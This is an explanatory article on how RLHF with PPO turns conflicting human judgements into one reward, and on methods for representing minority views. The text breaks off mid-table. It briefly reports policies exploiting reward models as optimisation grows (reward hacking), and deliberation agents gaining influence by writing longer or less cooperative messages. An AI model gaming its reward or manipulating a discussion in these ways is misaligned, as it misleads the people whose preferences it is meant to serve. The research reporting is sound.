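# Can RLHF with PPO represent conflicting and minority values?

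## How RLHF with PPO works, and what representing disagreement would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people's recorded judgements favour. People compare answers to the same prompt, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well by those predictions. The classic algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making ChatGPT's success possible.

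The people who compare a model's answers don't all want the same things. If a model is asked whether a city should close more of its streets to cars, a cyclist and a delivery driver may well prefer opposite answers, even though neither is confused. Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices and fits one score per answer to them. What happens to the minority view then depends on how the training works.

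### Demonstrations, comparisons and a score

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. In Lambert's example, a large base model received the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and calendar trivia.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method that later papers treat as standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained its model GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that responds in roughly the right form. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, and all later change is measured against a frozen copy of it. A language model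 seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy, and the frozen copy is called the reference policy.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each pair of answers in a ranking gives one comparison with a winner and a loser, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number for each prompt and answer instead of predicting the next word.

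Scores and choices need some link, and RLHF takes it from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance; a gap of 1 means that A wins 73 per cent of the time, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the logistic loss

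loss = −average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A. If the reward model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when A scores 0.405 higher than B. This gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, and σ(0.405) is 0.6. At a gap of 2, the loss rises to 0.927, because a gap that large implies that only 12 people in 100 would choose B, when 40 did.

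On a single pair, the 40 dissenters affect the result by holding the score gap at 0.405, whereas unanimity would push it up without limit. With many answers, if the reward model can set each score freely, the scores rank answers by their Borda score (the share of comparisons an answer wins against randomly drawn alternatives). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) places this result in the theory of voting.

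### What PPO does with the score

No person judges answers during the reinforcement learning stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 unlabeled customer prompts. In each round, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy to make answers that scored better than expected more likely. The resulting model, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, was trained on 256,000 answers over 500 rounds of 512.

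All of this serves one objective. PPO tries to make the following as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's probability for it. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a small β permits large moves.

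*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The study also tested weaker penalties. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, labellers' preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

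Whether a reward is good depends on what the policy usually receives on that prompt. A reward of 0.4 is good if the usual reward is 0.1, but poor if it is 0.9. PPO therefore trains another model, called the critic or value function, to estimate the expected reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that estimate.

In practice the policy writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reward model scores only the complete answer, so PPO has to divide the credit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, do it by tracking how the critic's estimate changes along the way:

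δ(t) = reward at step t + γ × V(t+1) − V(t).

V(t) is the critic's estimate at step t, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Both OpenAI language-model papers set γ to 1, which removes the discount. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of these changes from that token onwards. If the estimate jumps when an answer turns to, say, exemptions for disabled drivers, the jump raises the advantage of the tokens that introduced the topic. The KL penalty is also included, as a small deduction at every token.

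Then comes the update. PPO compares the probability that the changed policy gives an answer with the probability under the policy that wrote it; call the quotient the ratio. For each sampled answer (strictly, each token) it maximises

the smaller of: ratio × advantage, and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage.

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. Raising the probability of an answer that did better than expected therefore improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2, and lowering the probability of one that did worse helps only until the ratio reaches 0.8. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a change in the wrong direction is still penalized in full.

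PPO uses the clip because it takes several gradient steps on the same batch of samples, and without a limit those steps can ruin the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The version with neither a clip nor a penalty averaged −0.39, the clipped version 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty in place of the clip 0.74. Like the clip, that KL penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy, which changes every round, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

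In a small example, one prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and each answer is treated as a single step. Sixty percent of raters prefer A, so the reward model gives A a score of 0.405 and B a score of 0. The policy starts out the same as the reference policy, which gives each answer half the time. The example uses InstructGPT's settings, β = 0.02 and ε = 0.2.

In the first round, the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.405, or 0.203. The KL penalty is zero because the policy has not moved yet. A's advantage is +0.203 and B's is −0.203. Raising A's probability improves the objective until A reaches 60 per cent and B falls to 40 per cent, where their ratios are 1.2 and 0.8.

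The policy now matches the raters exactly, with A at 60 per cent, but nothing in the calculation makes it stop there. A is now more likely than under the reference policy, so it gets a KL penalty of 0.02 × log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.004. B is less likely than under the reference policy, so it gets a bonus of about the same size. After these adjustments, the rewards are 0.402 for A and 0.004 for B. Their average under the current policy is 0.243, so the advantages are +0.159 for A and −0.238 for B. The clip allows A to rise to 72 per cent in this round, and a third round could take it to 86. A real run may well stop short of the clip in any given round, but A's probability would still move in the same direction.

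Clipping limits only how fast the probability of the majority's answer rises. How far it rises depends on β. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with β at zero, a 51 to 49 split among the raters would be enough for the policy to give the majority's answer 100 per cent of the time.

### One number per answer

PPO receives a prompt, an answer and a numerical score. It has no record of who preferred which answer, how many people did, or whether the same people were repeatedly in the minority. The comparisons can include this information, but it is lost once the reward model turns them into scores.

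Two populations can both split 60 to 40 in favour of A for different reasons. In the first, everybody would prefer A on reflection, but the answers are long and the raters are in a hurry, so they click on the wrong one four times in ten. In the second, 60 people firmly want A, 40 firmly want B, and nobody makes mistakes. The reward model fits the same reward gap of 0.405 between A and B in both cases, so PPO trains the same policy. Pushing the policy towards A is right for the first population, because the votes for B were mistakes, but in the second it denies 40 people the answer they want.

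A rater's error is a choice the rater would take back after a second look or with better information. A difference in values remains after a second look. The practical test is to ask the same person again, because choices based on values repeat more consistently than errors do. Adding more raters doesn't distinguish the two. If errors are independent, more raters make it clearer which answer people prefer. But if raters' values are split 60 to 40, more raters only give a more precise estimate of that split, and the reward model still gives each answer a single score.

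Standard RLHF data rarely make it possible to tell whether labellers disagreed out of carelessness or conviction. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost, so nobody can tell how much of the other 27 per cent came from each. Halpern and colleagues explain that the usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model assumes annotators are interchangeable and treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared truth. They grant that this has worked on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a particular group of labellers and researchers, and that no one can train a system to suit everyone's preferences at once.

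### How much of this laboratories still use

Training after pretraining now includes more than the 2022 recipe. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides it into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

PPO's main successor is GRPO, which drops the critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard component of post-training. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) still calls PPO a standard technique, but presents GRPO as an improvement and uses it instead. PPO's share of current use is hard to quantify.

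The source of the reward has also changed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* lists three sources: a checking program, a language model that grades answers against a written rubric, and a reward model fitted to human preferences using the Bradley–Terry model. The last remains attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer and people's values differ most.

According to the developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main reward in Beam's GRPO training came from a generative reward model, a language model that judged whether each new answer was better than an anchor answer. Scoring answers singly worked less well, because the scores bunched together in about a quarter of the available range. Over-optimisation was again a problem under the team's first recipe, with quality peaking early and then collapsing as the policy exploited the reward model. When human raters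 checked the result, they preferred Beam to a rival model, GLM 5.2, in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, against the 56.5 per cent that the developer's automated arena had predicted.

If Beam is typical, which one report cannot show, human comparisons are no longer the main training signal. They are now used earlier, in whatever training gave the AI judge its preferences, and in the final test. This changes less for people in the minority than one might expect, because GRPO, like PPO, uses one number per answer, and an AI judge's verdict contains no more information about who would have dissented than a reward model's score does.

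### What would count as representing a minority

"Minority" here means the people who hold the less common view on a question. They need not be a demographic group, and the same person can be in the majority on one prompt and the minority on the next. Whether a training method represents them depends on what the method should achieve, and there are several competing aims.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the question about car-free streets with a hypothetical population in which 50 per cent would expand them broadly, 30 per cent would expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent would keep current access for cars. Now suppose each group values each possible answer on a scale from 0 to 10, as follows.

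| What the model answers | Broad expansion group (50%) | Exemptions group (30%) | Current access group (20%) | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Expand with exemptions | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Keep current access | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2.9 | 0 |
| One of the three at random, in proportions 50/30/20 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

Average welfare is the mean value that people in the population place on the model's output. To maximize it, a developer should train the model to recommend broad expansion, which has an average welfare of 7.4, even though a fifth of the population places no value on that answer.

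A max–min objective maximizes the welfare of the worst-served group. Here it selects expansion with exemptions, where no group falls below 6. This lowers average welfare by 0.2 points, which seems small, though the loss could be larger in other cases.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, treat these two as ends of one scale. If person i among n people gives an answer the value j(i), the welfare of the answer is

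w = (average of j(i)^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0 this is the plain average. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest value in the population. In the table the choice has already changed by α = 1, where broad expansion scores 0 because one group's zero makes the whole product zero, and exemptions score 7.0. Choosing α is a moral decision that data cannot settle. The formula also treats a 6 from one person as equal to a 6 from another, which Sorensen and colleagues list among its limitations. Pairwise comparisons add to this problem because they record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

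Sorensen and colleagues add three further aims, which they call forms of pluralism. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population would, so here it would recommend broad expansion in half of its replies, exemptions in 30 per cent and current access in 20 per cent. This is the right target for a model that stands in for survey respondents. For giving advice, the table shows that it does worse than always recommending exemptions, both on average and for the worst-served group. It also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it makes little sense where behaviour has to be predictable, as in customer support.

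An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. On car-free streets, the reply would lay out all three positions. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision gives fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Stating how much support each position has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues note that models at the time were poor at this.

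A steerable model follows a viewpoint that the user states. If the user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons faithfully from that priority, without falling back on the majority's view or a caricature of the minority's. If every user stated a view and the reply concerned nobody else, each group in the table could have its 10. Both conditions are hard to meet. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that adapt to different groups, but warned that such models could still affect the wider society. Developers would also have to decide which viewpoints a user may ask for.

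A single model may not satisfy all of these, since average welfare, max–min and distributional matching each favor a different policy in the table. Sorensen and colleagues note that the Overton and distributional aims can also conflict. The Overton aim requires the same three-part reply every time, while the distributional aim requires each reply to take a single position, which varies from reply to reply. A claim that a method "preserves minority values" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sense, and evidence for one sense is not evidence for another. Standard RLHF does not explicitly aim at any of the five. Its objective is the expected score from a model fitted to pooled choices, and whether that comes close to average welfare, let alone the others, has to be worked out.

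The population being represented must also be specified. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that attributes each group's opinions to the other still reproduces the overall 50/50 split exactly. Detecting this mistake requires separate records of each group's choices, which exist only if the people who collected the judgements asked enough members of each group and recorded which group they belonged to.

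## Collecting judgements from people who disagree

When developers choose raters, they also decide which disagreements a model can learn from. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using judgements from about 40 contractors, but a group that size can miss a small minority. If 5 per cent of a population hold some view, a random sample of 40 people has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it.

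### Whom to recruit

Recruiting equal numbers from each group fixes this only for the groups the developer thought of. A group that makes up a tenth of the population may then supply half of the judgements, so the developer has to either weight the judgements to match the population or accept an average that describes the sample rather than the population.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They hired 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balance of gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country. An open model without safety filtering wrote 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. Each person scored five answers from this pool for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

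Raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85.3 per cent of cases. This includes one-point differences, such as a 4 against a 5, which are common on a five-point scale even among people who broadly agree.

Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic and 20.9 per cent less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9 per cent more sensitive and 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated them 58 per cent more sensitive and 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6 per cent less helpful than younger people did. These figures come from an ordinal regression that controls for the other characteristics, so they are presumably changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the average rating.

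Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For toxicity ratings, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group that Ali and colleagues used for training. Quotas by gender or ethnicity are therefore a crude way to find people who hold a minority view, though they are better than recruiting without quotas.

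### What to ask

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose two answers about car-free streets both recommend expanding them, one politely and the other curtly. A delivery driver who wants to keep current access will probably pick the polite one, and the dataset will record a preference for an answer that recommends expansion.

Language models make this problem worse by answering alike. Zhang and colleagues, who released the Community Alignment dataset in 2025, compared 21 leading models with about 15,000 people in five countries. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's, which limits the disagreement that preference datasets can express. Zhang and colleagues propose sampling more varied answers. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues, addresses a different problem by linking each judgement to the person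 who made it.

The wording of the question matters too. Among answers that Ali and colleagues' participants rated as emotionally aware, 20.8 per cent were also rated toxic and 33.5 per cent stereotypically biased. If a form only asks which of two such answers is better, one rater may judge emotional awareness and another stereotyping, and the label won't show which quality each rater judged. Separate scores for each quality avoid this, but they take longer to collect, and people use rating scales differently, with some never choosing the endpoints.

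### One comparison per person, or several

Two populations of 100 people each choose between answers A and B. In the first, nobody cares which answer they get, so everyone picks at random. In the second, 50 people strongly want A and 50 strongly want B. If a developer asks each person once, both populations split about 50 to 50. The developer can tell them apart by asking the same people again, which also helps to tell errors from values. The table gives the expected results.

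| Population | Chose A twice | Switched | Chose B twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Two opposed camps | 50 | 0 | 50 |

This works only if people don't just remember their first choice and repeat it, and if the camps' views are stable. The developer also needs to know that two labels came from the same person. An anonymous ID number for each rater is enough, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically collect such datasets without keeping any rater identifier.

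An option to abstain also helps. Without one, people with no preference have to pick an answer, and their answers look like real preferences. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous binary labels cannot separate lasting disagreement from this indifference, but repeating questions and letting people abstain can.

The two questions don't have to be the same. Ge and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features, written θ. An answer's value to a person is the weighted sum of its features, and the person picks the answer with the higher value.

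Suppose answers differ in only two ways, how far they favour car access and how long they are. In population X, half the people want more access, half want less, and nobody cares about length. In population Y, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about access. One question offers a long answer in favour of access against a short one opposed to it. Another offers a short answer in favour against a long one opposed. Each question splits both populations 50 to 50, and no single question can distinguish them. But if each person answers both, everyone in X takes the same side on access twice, while everyone in Y switches sides because they choose by length.

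A developer who only wants to maximise average welfare can ignore the difference between X and Y, since every answer has an average value of zero in both populations. But the difference matters to a developer who cares about the worst-served group, because an answer that takes a stand on car access pleases half the people in X and harms the other half, while in Y it harms nobody.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let q be the difference in features between the two answers in a question, drawn at random from all directions, and let yes(q) be 1 if the person picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. For one person,

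average of yes(q) × q = c × θ,

where c is a constant that depends only on the number of features. The questions a person says yes to point, on average, in the direction of that person's weights. Averaging over many people who each answer one question therefore gives the population's average weights, and these are enough to calculate the average welfare of any answer. With two questions per person, q₁ and q₂,

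average of yes(q₁) × yes(q₂) × (q₁ ⊗ q₂) = c² × average of (θ ⊗ θ).

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The right-hand side shows how people's weights vary together, which a developer can use to calculate how unequally an answer would serve the population. Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights, though estimating it this way takes more raters.

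*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) seems to contradict the first half of this, because it holds that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even average welfare. Halpern and colleagues give an example with a single pair of answers. Suppose people choose according to the logistic function, 68 per cent of them value A above B by 1 point, and the other 32 per cent value B above A by 4. The votes split almost evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, yet B is better on average by 0.6 points. The logistic function flattens large differences, so the extra strength of the 32 per cent's preference has little effect on the vote.

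The two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weights have the same length, so nobody cares more than anybody else in total. This is as much an ethical choice as a technical one. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any given direction, which is optimistic even for a laboratory with a large model to write the answers.

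Other kinds of question get more information from each person. For example, a developer can ask whether someone *strongly* prefers A. Many people in the divided population would say yes, but nobody in the indifferent one would. Ge and colleagues prove that one such question per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences for almost any threshold of "strongly", provided that the threshold is the same for everyone and the developer controls the size of the difference between the answers.

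Raters can also pick the best of three answers. Each choice gives two comparisons, since the winner beats both of the others, and these are known to come from the same person even in a dataset without rater identifiers. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such choices reveal essentially everything about the distribution of preferences under suitable structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly concludes from work by Chidambaram and colleagues that, if hidden subgroups have systematically different preferences, comparisons between two answers can mix their signals in ways that no later analysis can undo without further assumptions.

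Response times are easy to record, and Halpern and colleagues note that they can indicate how strongly people feel, assuming that people choose quickly when the choice is easy. But a response may also be slow because the answer is long, the person reads slowly or something interrupts them, so the method needs to model other causes of delay.

### What to do with conflicting labels

When several people rate the same answer differently, the developer can keep all the ratings or reduce them to one. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling such disagreement by fine-tuning seven small models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' outputs. The table shows the change in toxicity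 from the same models before fine-tuning.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. This matters because many developers take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which, as Halpern and colleagues point out, amounts to adopting a different voting rule. The rating scale made a smaller difference. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-way scale.

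The amount of data may explain part of this. Keeping every rating gives the model 5,475 toxicity ratings to learn from, whereas requiring full agreement discards most of the answers. The two-way scale also dropped every neutral rating.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models both safer and more inclusive, but their evidence supports the claim about safety much better than the one about inclusion. Averaging the ratings removes any record of who dissented, yet it achieved 95 per cent of the reduction that keeping every rating did. The size of the reduction therefore can't show whether dissenters are represented.

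The models trained on a single group's ratings show the same problem. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The choice of raters therefore changes the model, but these gaps don't show which model serves people better, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of emotional awareness to all of them. Black participants had judged the original answers far more emotionally aware than White participants had, so they may well prefer the model that GPT-4o-mini scored lower. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but that leaves open whose standard the experts were using. Finding out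 whether a group is represented requires asking its members to judge the finished model.

Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic, when training models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when that was the only goal, so adding the second goal made the reduction smaller. The experiment did not include PPO, and the same scorer judged all the models, so the results are not evidence that DPO preserves minority views better.

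### When AI simulators supply most of the labels

Collecting several judgements from each person costs more than collecting one, and developers already use language models to supply labels cheaply. Given a description of a person, a language model can simulate them by predicting which answer they would choose. These predictions will be more accurate for some people than for others, so a developer who can afford only a few real labels has to decide whose predictions to correct with them.

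Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, turn this into a calculation. They measure how well the data represent a person as one minus the average squared error of that person's predicted choices. A real label reduces the error on its comparison to zero. Before buying one, their method estimates the error by asking other language models for predictions. If the simulator gives probability p to a choice and the other models give it μ on average, the estimated error is

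s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

Suppose the simulator predicts a 90 per cent chance that a person prefers the first answer, while the other models estimate 40 per cent. Then s is 0.49, compared with 0.25 if all the models estimate 50 per cent. The method therefore prioritises confident predictions that are probably wrong over uncertain ones.

It then ranks the possible questions roughly by

s × group weight × (person's current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

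The group weight lets a developer favour a chosen group, and ρ controls how much the method favours people whom the data currently represent badly. At ρ = 1, it gives these people no extra weight. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts 59 per cent more for someone whose accuracy is 0.75 than for someone at 0.85.

Ding and colleagues collected real labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons and doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with ρ at −5. In their collection of African personas, average accuracy rose from 81.9 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 85.5 when they picked questions at random. Accuracy rose from 77.1 to 87.1 for the worst-represented tenth and from 81.0 to 94.4 for the group with doubled weight. With ρ at 1, however, doubling the group's weight used more than a third of the labelling budget on about a tenth of the people, and accuracy fell for the worst-represented.

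Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the mixed labels. Their method closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average accuracy between training on simulated labels alone and training on true labels alone, while the best alternative closed 50 to 59 per cent. Its advantage over that alternative was at most 0.52 percentage points. Changing whom the method favoured altered the dataset a great deal, but it moved the trained policies' scores by no more than 0.13 points in the two collections where they tested this.

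The personas' preferences in the training experiments were synthetic, not collected from people, and "buying" a label meant revealing one already in the dataset. Thirteen people ranked some of the models' written answers, but they judged how well each answer suited a described persona, so their rankings may differ from those of people who fit the description.

A harder problem is that language models may make the same mistakes. Suppose the simulator and all the other models assign a 90 per cent probability to a member of some small community preferring A, when the true probability is 20 per cent. The estimated error is 0.09, but the real error is 0.65. The method would spend its budget elsewhere because it relies on the assumption it ought to check. Ding and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the best allocation for the *estimated* errors, which gives no protection against a stereotype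 that every model has learned.

### Asking for reasons and principles

Even a perfect record of everyone's choices omits their reasons. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) object to treating preferences as an adequate stand-in for values. Two people may both choose the answer that recommends car-free streets with exemptions, one because her neighbour uses a wheelchair and the other because he owns a delivery company. They will disagree on the next prompt, about exempting only disabled drivers, but a reward model trained on their first votes could not predict that.

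Comparisons can reveal the reasons behind people's choices, much as Ge and colleagues recover a person's weights from votes, if the features include the right considerations and each person answers enough questions. People's stated reasons aren't perfectly reliable either, but asking the wheelchair user's neighbour why she chose as she did would take only one question.

One alternative is to ask people for principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. Collective Constitutional AI, by Huang and colleagues (2024), draws the list from public input. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the problem from judgements to principles, because somebody still has to combine different people's principles into one constitution and then use discretion when they conflict. For example, "protect people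 with limited mobility" and "reduce traffic" may both get wide support, but neither determines who may drive down the street.

Another way to collect judgements is to let people argue through AI agents. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) gave each person an agent that interviews them and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. A separate agent drafts a policy and revises it after each round. At first the policies were in prose, but the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The team therefore switched to policies that divide a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

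In the main experiment, 746 people tried joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction with these procedures was 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches the questionnaire that people filled in after each procedure. The share is 58 per cent when calculated from the direct comparison of all three procedures, and 40 per cent when calculated from ratings during the discussions.

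People can be satisfied with a procedure that ignores them. Some participants noticed the difference between being consulted and having influence, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Each person's discussion partners were all AI personas, so no human minority ever faced a human majority. No one trained a model on the resulting policies, so the study tests a way of collecting judgements but does not show what a reward model would learn from them.

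### Raters who misreport

If people know how a developer will use their votes or arguments, they have a reason to misstate their views. In the car-free streets example, 50 per cent of people favour broad expansion, 30 per cent favour exemptions and 20 per cent favour current access. If everyone votes honestly, broad expansion and exemptions get the same Borda score. Each wins half of its comparisons with the other and 80 per cent of its comparisons with current access, for an average of 65 per cent.

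Suppose that ten in every hundred people support broad expansion but falsely say they prefer current access over exemptions. Exemptions then win only 70 per cent of those comparisons, their score drops to 60, and broad expansion comes out ahead. Attention checks and repeated questions won't catch these people, because they are paying attention and can repeat the same false answer. A minority can use the same tactic, but it has fewer votes.

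Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may hold any preferences, every voting rule that picks one winner from three or more options can reward a false vote, unless a single person dictates the result. Narrower questions allow better protection against false votes. Suppose three people want 20, 30 and 70 per cent of a city's streets closed to cars. If the city takes the average, 40, the third person can claim to want 100 and raise the result to 50. If it takes the median, 30, exaggerating doesn't change the result. But the median would still be 30 if the third person really wanted 100, so it prevents exaggeration by leaving out how far the minority is from the result. Economists often propose instead to charge people for the effect of their report on everyone else, which is awkward when the raters are paid contractors and the outcome is a chatbot's tone.

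Deliberation can also be gamed. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 pulled the result further towards their person's wishes than agents running on the four other models. Stating a preference in numbers also increased an agent's influence, but exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them plainly. About 80 per cent of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed speaking budget, but nobody has yet tested this in this setting.

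## What one reward model learns from conflicting judgements

Even if every rater is honest and careful and a developer can collect unlimited comparisons, the raters still disagree, and the reward model still gives each answer a single number. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their choices resolves the disagreement by a voting rule called the Borda count. A developer who uses the standard loss gets this rule even if they would have chosen a different one.

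### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

For a prompt with a fixed list of answers, P(A, B) is the share of people who choose A over B. The proof assumes an idealised case in which people compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model can change one answer's score without affecting the others.

Start with a single pair. Its contribution to the loss is

−P(A, B) × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(B, A) × log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

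If r(A) rises slightly, this changes at the rate

σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A, B),

which is the share of people that the model predicts will choose A, minus the share that actually does.

At the best fit, no small change in r(A) can reduce the total loss, so these differences add up to zero across all of A's rivals. A's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual average, which is its Borda score, even if the model is wrong about every individual pair.

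Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of an answer with score t against the whole list, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. This convention shifts every Borda score in the same way, so it doesn't change their order. The function f is the same for every answer and always rises with t. Since each answer's Borda score equals f of its fitted score, one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

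Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the result for RLHF. It also covers the case where the developer penalizes large scores, which keeps the scores finite when one answer wins every comparison. The penalty shrinks the scores but preserves their order.

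### A compromise that loses

Suppose 60 per cent of raters value answer A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0. The other 40 per cent value B at 1, C at 0.8 and A at 0. Raters always pick the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Comparisons won | Fitted reward | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.6 |
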